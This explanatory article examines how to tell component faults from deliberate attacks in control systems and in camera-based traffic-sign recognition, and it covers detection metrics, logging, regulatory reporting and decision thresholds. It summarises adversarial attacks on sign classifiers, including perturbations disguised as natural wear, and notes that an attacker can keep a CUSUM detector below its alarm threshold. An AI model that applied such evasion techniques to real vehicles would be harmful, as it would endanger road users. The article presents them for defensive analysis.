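Control engineers have tried to draw the line between faults and attacks mathematically. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, consider a machine whose condition a few numbers describe, such as a temperature and a pressure. A filter predicts how these numbers should change and estimates any unexplained push on them, written η. Faults can push only in certain directions, which make up the fault space, and attacks can push only in the directions of the attack space.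 The metric compares the two distances:

M(η) = distance from η to the attack space − distance from η to the fault space

A positive result means a fault, a negative result means an attack, and at zero the method cannot tell.

In their example, two numbers describe the machine. An attack of size 1 pushes them by B = (3, 2), and a fault of size 1 pushes them by E = (2, 5). Each space is therefore a straight line through zero. The distance from a point (a, b) to the line along (c, d) is |ad − bc| / √(c² + d²), so the unit fault lies |2 × 2 − 5 × 3| / √13, or about 3.05, from the attack line. It lies on the fault line, so it scores +3.05. The table adds three other cases:

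| Anomaly | Push | Distance to attack line | Distance to fault line | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fault | (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 |
| Unit attack | (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 |
| Attack closest to the unit fault | (3.69, 2.46) | 0 | 2.51 | −2.51 |
| A fault nobody listed | (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.93 | −0.37 |

Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack on this machine, and the metric classified both correctly. It took about 0.2 seconds to classify the fault correctly because the filter's first estimates were inaccurate.

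The last row shows that the metric can mislabel a fault as an attack when a part fails in a way the designers did not foresee, because it still compares the push only with the two spaces it was given. The score also shrinks with the anomaly. A fault a hundredth as large scores only +0.03, which measurement noise could easily turn negative.

### Can an attack copy a fault exactly?

Roy and Dey also state that an attack of size α is indistinguishable from a fault of size f if α = B†Ef, where B† is the generalised inverse of B. This condition is too weak, because the formula gives the attack whose effect is closest to the fault's, and a closest attack always exists, even when its effect is very different from the fault's.

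In their own example, the formula gives an attack of size 16/13, or about 1.23, for a unit fault. This is the third row of the table. Its score of −2.51 marks it clearly as an attack, so it doesn't mimic anything. For exact mimicry, the push from the attack has to equal the push from the fault, which requires

BB†Ef = Ef

An attack can copy a fault only if the two spaces share a nonzero direction. The lines along (3, 2) and (2, 5) cross only at zero, so no attack on this machine can copy a fault. If a unit fault pushed by (6, 4) instead, an attack of size 2 would match it exactly, and every fault and every attack would score zero.

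The method assumes that the machine is linear, meaning that doubling an input doubles its effect, and that the filter receives a measurement of every variable that describes the machine's state. It also assumes that an attacker changes the commands sent to the machine but doesn't tamper with the sensors, and that a fault and an attack never occur together. Finally, engineers must know the directions of all possible faults in advance, for instance from a failure mode and effects analysis like the one Ceccarelli and Secci carried out for cameras.

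A camera with a neural network does not meet most of these assumptions. The attacks that matter for sign reading change what the sensor records, which Roy and Dey rule out. Networks are also not linear, so a sticker may have no effect at one size but change the reading from "Stop" to "No Parking" at a slightly larger one. There is also no fixed pair of directions, because the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the picture.

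Applying the metric to the picture before it reaches the network would not help much. If an attacker can change any pixel, the attack space contains every possible picture, so the distance to it is always zero and M can never be positive. Listed faults would all score zero, and any fault not on the list would look like an attack.

Attackers can also deliberately make their changes look like natural damage. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of clean and damaged signs to make clean signs look worn. A short list of numbers controls the cracks, rust, peeling paint and dirt that the network adds. They then adjusted these numbers step by step to lower a classifier's confidence in the correct sign. The resulting signs resemble naturally damaged ones but misled classifiers in both digital images and physical tests.

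In Roy and Dey's terms, the method searches for attacks inside the fault space. It was built to avoid unnatural patterns, so a detector that looks for them has little to find. Training on the method's pictures made classifiers better at reading signs with real damage, which suggests that the pictures' resemblance to such damage is more than superficial.

Irshad and colleagues describe the damage as emerging gradually through exposure to the weather. Real wear does, but an attacker can't wait for rust to form the right shape and would have to apply it. Inspecting the sign itself may therefore reveal manipulation that the camera image doesn't show. A road worker who touches the sign will notice if the rust is printed on a film, but somebody who scraped and corroded the metal itself would be much harder to catch.

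### A channel the attacker cannot reach

Many alarms in control systems do not distinguish attacks from faults. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses a single symbol for both. One detector in the paper, CUSUM, keeps a running total. At each step it adds the deviation between the measured and predicted values, subtracts a fixed allowance, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This catches small errors that persist, but the alarm shows only that something is wrong. An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep the total just below it, and Murguia and Ruths calculate how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm.

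Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, distinguish faults from attacks by using two filters, one at each end of the communication link between the machine and its control centre. A broken part affects the data both filters receive, so their estimates still agree. If somebody alters the commands or measurements on the way, the filters receive different data and their estimates differ. Additional detectors respond to faults but not to attacks.

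In simulations, the method handled a covert attack, in which the attacker changes the commands and removes their effect from the measurements sent back, so the control centre sees nothing unusual. It also distinguished such an attack from faults that occurred at the same time. An older method that Taheri and colleagues tried for comparison misclassified a fault as an attack.

The method assumes that the attacker doesn't control all the channels between the filters, though the attacker may know every detail of the filters themselves. In the example, the attacker controls two of the four channels. An attacker who controlled all four could make the false data agree at both ends. The method also assumes that attackers can reach only the communication channels and that the machine is linear.

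A car's camera could sign each frame with a secret key that an attacker cannot reach, so that altered frames fail a check at the car's computer. A loose cable can also corrupt a frame, but a frame with valid image data and a forged signature would be hard to explain as an accident.

This scheme cannot detect a sticker on the sign, because the sticker is part of the scene before the camera takes the picture. The image sent through the channel matches the image received, and both are misleading. A film on the lens or a lamp beside the road would go undetected for the same reason. A trusted channel can expose only tampering that happens after the camera captures the image.

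### When the accident and the attack are identical

Some attacks leave no measurable evidence that they were deliberate. If somebody presses a wet leaf onto a sign without glue, it may end up exactly where the wind could have left it. Similarly, a deliberate scratch on a lens may look like one made by gravel, and a deliberately flipped bit may look like one flipped by a cosmic ray.

Better instruments can't show whether an error was deliberate if an attack and an accident would leave the same physical state. Every test of the sign, the camera or the picture would then have the same chance of each result in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the results don't change the relative odds of attack and accident, however many tests are run. A sharper image or a more accurate detector could describe a leaf on the sign better, for example, but couldn't show whether somebody put it there.

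Only evidence about people could change the odds that the error was deliberate, but cars may still help to find it. If one car's saved frame shows a clean sign at 14:10 and another's shows the leaf at 14:25, the police know which 15 minutes of footage to request from nearby cameras. Footage of somebody on a ladder at the sign would prove that the leaf did not blow there.

It would not prove what the person wanted. People put things on signs as jokes, as protests or for research, and someone who happened to choose a harmful position would look the same on film as someone who had calculated it. But an attacker who used a program to find the best position, as Etim did, might still have that program and the test pictures on a laptop. Those files, or a message describing the plan, could show an intention that examining the leaf would not.

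## Who acts on the report, and what does a wrong attribution cost?

In Intel's design, the car sends a mismatch report to the sign service, the manufacturer and the authorities. The police can search a suspect's laptop, but they are rarely the first to see the report. In practice, at least six groups could act on the "No Parking" report, and each needs different parts of it.

| Recipient | What it needs | What it can do |
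|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's defect team | Saved images, software version, self-test results | Run a replay test, repair the car, retrain the network, start a recall |
| Manufacturer's security team | The same data, plus security logs and software fingerprints | Preserve evidence, shut out an intruder, warn other operators |
| Map provider | The sign's position, an image, the version of the record | Correct the record for every car that uses it |
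| Road authority | The location and an image | Inspect, clean or replace the sign |
| Police | Exact times, original files, the object itself | Collect camera footage, question people, search devices |
| Safety regulator | Similar cases from the whole fleet | Demand internal data, investigate, seek a recall |

These jobs can interfere with each other. A road crew that peels off the stickers and throws them away repairs the sign but destroys the police's best evidence. A map provider that overwrites the old record, or a manufacturer that updates the car's software, can also destroy evidence. Each group should therefore copy or photograph what it is about to change, and the crew should keep the stickers.

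Somebody also has to be responsible for the case while the cause is unknown. In their risk profile for sign recognition, Carlton and Eshete propose that each manufacturer appoint a specialist to keep a register of risks, listing the likelihood and impact of each and the people responsible for it. Everyone who works on the system would report new risks to that specialist, and drivers and the public would have their own channel for reporting incidents. This proposal would keep a report from getting lost between two departments.

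### Three standards for one misreading

Engineers at the manufacturer divide the possible causes among three international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a worn memory chip. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a network that can't read a sign against a low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of the vehicle's electronics, so it applies if somebody changes the network's weights.

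The three call for different kinds of analysis. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Under ISO 21448, they look for conditions that trigger errors in a working system, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and mismatch reports are a good source of those. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they rate the possible harm and how feasible an attack would be. Feasibility ratings don't measure how often attacks happen, so the security analysis can't provide the missing prior probability of an attack. For example, almost anyone can put a sticker on a sign, but that doesn't show how many people do it to fool cars.

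A component fault clearly belongs under ISO 26262 and a model error under ISO 21448. Worn signs and outdated maps also fit best under ISO 21448, because designers should expect both. A sticker designed to fool the network is harder to assign. The attack is deliberate, which suggests the security team, but the attacker never touches the car's electronics, and the weakness is in a network that runs as designed. If each team leaves the case to the other, the weakness will remain. It makes more sense for the security team to investigate the attacker's method and look for other targets while the developers make the network more robust.

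### Two logs that nobody compares

The car's software is divided in the same way. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes a widely used software architecture with separate modules for faults and security events. Its Diagnostic Event Manager stores the car's trouble codes. Its Intrusion Detection System Manager collects security events, such as a message that fails an authenticity check, and filters out the less important ones. The car can store the rest in a separate memory from ordinary faults, or send them to the manufacturer's security centre.

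Suppose a car rejects one message on the camera's data link at 14:10:01, logs a checksum error in the camera image at 14:10:02, and reads a sign as "No Parking" at 14:10:03. The security analyst sees only the rejected message and ignores it. The mechanic sees only the brief checksum error and finds nothing wrong the next day. Someone who saw all three entries would examine the data link closely but could not assume an attack, because a loose connector could cause both errors.

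Filtering can remove half of this evidence before anyone sees it. The diagnostic module may never store a brief fault, and a manufacturer can set the security module to ignore an event until it has happened several times. A simple remedy would be for both modules to keep their unfiltered events from the few seconds before and after every mismatch, timestamped by the same clock and labelled with a shared case number.

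Joining the logs also produces coincidences. If a car logs one harmless security event per hour of driving, the chance that one falls within ten seconds of a given mismatch is about 20/3,600, or 0.6%. Among 10,000 mismatch reports, roughly 56 would have a security event that close by chance. A sticker on a sign involves no failed part and no intrusion into the car's network, so it triggers neither module, and two empty logs are no evidence against that kind of attack.

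### What companies have to report

American companies must report crashes, not misread signs. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect from 16 June 2025 until April 2028, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. They have five days to report a crash in which somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated systems, they also have five days to report a crash if a vehicle had to be towed, and they report many lesser crashes monthly.

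If a car reads "No Parking", drives straight across the junction and hits nothing, its manufacturer does not have to report the incident under this order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA considered comments on the order's scope and left it unchanged, partly because reports of near misses would add to companies' workload. NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports, and the notice was part of its application. The previous approval, from March 2023, was for three years.

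Companies do not have to state the cause of a crash in their reports to NHTSA. The agency's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which defines the earlier form, lists fields for hardware and software versions but none for the cause, and NHTSA has since shortened the form. A company that knows the cause can describe it in the free-text narrative, but that is one of only three fields whose text it can ask NHTSA to keep confidential, so the public may never see the explanation.

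NHTSA has good reason not to insist on a cause at that stage, because the five days start when a company hears of an alleged crash, even if it has not confirmed the facts. Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports, and NHTSA replied that this would delay important information. Demanding a cause within five days would probably also produce a lot of guesses.

American manufacturers must also report safety defects, even when there has been no crash. Once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have such a defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. The standard recall report does have a section for the cause, which Tesla filled in for its short-circuiting computers, but a manufacturer files this report only after concluding that its own product is defective.

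UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for cyberattacks and ensure that data is available for forensic analysis. They must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. If a manufacturer wrongly files an attack under "model error", the attack is left out of that report, which also makes attacks look rarer than they are.

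UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on suitable roads without the driver watching. The car must record certain events with their date and time, including each request for the driver to take over and each severe failure. For some events it also records a reason, such as a system failure or the driver pressing the brake. The recorded reason shows why control changed hands but doesn't identify what went wrong in the camera or the network. A car that misreads a sign with high confidence and drives on may record none of these events.

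For fully automated vehicles, the EU has a further approval regulation, 2022/1426. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its life and must have a safety management system. General EU vehicle law also requires manufacturers to tell the authorities immediately if a vehicle presents a serious risk. New cars in the EU must also have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking around a crash. American rules specify what such a recorder must store but don't require cars to have one. In both places, a misreading without a crash will usually leave nothing in the recorder.

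UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving in June, but it is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe an approach that relies more on safety management, a documented safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on pass/fail tests. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs contains reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". Those thresholds will probably determine whether a manufacturer has to report a missed stop sign that hurt nobody.

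Neither the American crash report nor the two UN regulations already in force require a company to say whether the cause was a component fault, a model error or an attack. An investigator who obtains the official records will usually learn what happened and when, but will still have to find out why.

### What three videos can show

Evidence can also come from outside the company. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened a file, DP26010, on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. The file covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The petition links to three videos. The agency counts four reports, three of them from social media, and the fourth may be the petition itself, which has its own complaint number. None of the incidents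 involved a crash, so the standing order would not have required Tesla to report them.

The agency has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, a deadline Lambert calculates as about 21 January 2027 (*NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). Granting the petition would open a formal defect investigation. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones*, 2026). The agency has acted on outside video before, asking Tesla for information after online clips appeared to show one robotaxi in the wrong lane and another speeding (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos*, 2025).

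An authentic, unedited video can establish the speeding quite well. The dashes of an American lane line typically repeat every 40 feet. A car that passes three such intervals in 2.5 seconds covers 48 feet per second, or about 33 mph. At 30 frames a second, misjudging the start and the end by one frame each changes the result by less than 1 mph. If the same video shows a 20 mph school sign with its beacon flashing, the car was clearly too fast.

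The video does not show why the car exceeded the school-zone limit. The camera may have missed the sign, or the car may have read it correctly but treated the school zone as inactive. The map may have had the wrong hours. The software may have had the correct limit but kept up with faster traffic, in which case there was no mismatch between its limit and the sign. A component fault or a tampered sign could produce the same footage.

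Three values from the car's log would largely show where the problem arose: the limit the camera read, the limit in the map, and the speed the software planned. If the software planned 20 mph and the car did 33, the problem is in the controls. If it planned 33 although both sources gave 20, the developers should look at the driving rules. If it planned 33 because one source gave 35, that source needs checking. NHTSA can demand such data in an investigation.

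Three videos also can't show how often the cars speed, because people rarely post clips of a robotaxi passing a school at the correct speed. The petition doesn't allege sabotage. If the cars turned out to speed at many schools, a design problem would be far more likely than tampering with all the signs.

### When a suspicion justifies action

Nobody investigating a mismatch will be certain of the cause before having to decide what to do. Suppose p is the probability of an attack, F is the cost of acting when there was no attack, and M is the cost of not acting when there was one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

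p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed attack costs 20,000 in any currency. If sending a road crew costs 200, the threshold is 200/20,200, or about 1%. If taking the vehicle out of service costs 5,000, the threshold is 5,000/25,000, or 20%. The stickers in the earlier example, with a 7% probability of an attack, would therefore justify sending a crew but not taking the vehicle out of service.

The formula treats the action as free and fully effective when there is an attack. If the 5,000 has to be paid whether or not there is an attack, the threshold for a shutdown rises to 5,000/20,000, or 25%. If an inspection would find only half of all attacks, its threshold roughly doubles to 2%.

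The action also has to suit the kind of attack. Shutting down one car does nothing about a sticker on a sign. A shutdown should depend on the probability that somebody tampered with the vehicle itself, and stickers on a sign are hardly evidence of that. A road inspection is useful even without an attacker, because the crew can also find a worn sign or confirm that the map is wrong, so it is worth doing even when the probability of an attack is below 1%.

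The costs in the formula are often hard to estimate. A false accusation costs more than the shutdown if investigators then stop looking for the real cause. If a broken camera goes unrepaired and causes another 3,000 in damage on average, F rises to 8,000 and the threshold to about 29%. A missed attack also costs more the longer it lasts. If 50 susceptible cars pass the sign each day, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a crash that costs 100,000, the expected cost is 5,000 a day, or 20,000 after four days.

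How likely an attack must be to justify taking cars out of service depends on how many cars are involved. Suppose a missed attack would cost 200,000 and taking a car out of service costs 5,000. Taking out one car is justified if the probability of an attack is above about 2.4%. If the company would have to take out 500 cars, a false alarm costs 2.5 million and the threshold rises to about 93%. A company facing that choice should look for a cheaper response, such as routing its cars around the junction until a crew has been there.

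### Why the car should not wait

The car itself has much less time. At 50 km/h it needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. If it detects the mismatch 40 metres before the junction, it has to start braking within 8 metres, or just under 0.6 seconds, which is too soon for a replay test or a road crew to help.

The car can choose a safe response without knowing the cause. If there may be a stop sign ahead, it should slow down and prepare to stop, whether the doubt comes from a dirty lens, an old map or a sticker. The same rule applies, using the probability of a real stop sign instead of the probability of an attack. If running a real stop sign is 100 times as harmful as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever that probability is above about 1%. A map record of a stop sign will normally put it far above that.

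Obeying the stricter sign is not always safest, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a phantom 30 km/h sign may cause a crash. It should instead slow gradually, warn the driver and check the next camera frames. A car without a driver can ask a remote operator for help or look for a safe place to stop.

This caution can end once the car has passed the junction and its checks are normal, unlike the lock-out in DENSO's patent. The manufacturer can tell other cars to treat the junction as a stop until a crew has inspected the sign. An attacker could exploit this to slow traffic there, but the delay does little harm and the manufacturer can cancel the instruction as soon as the crew reports back.
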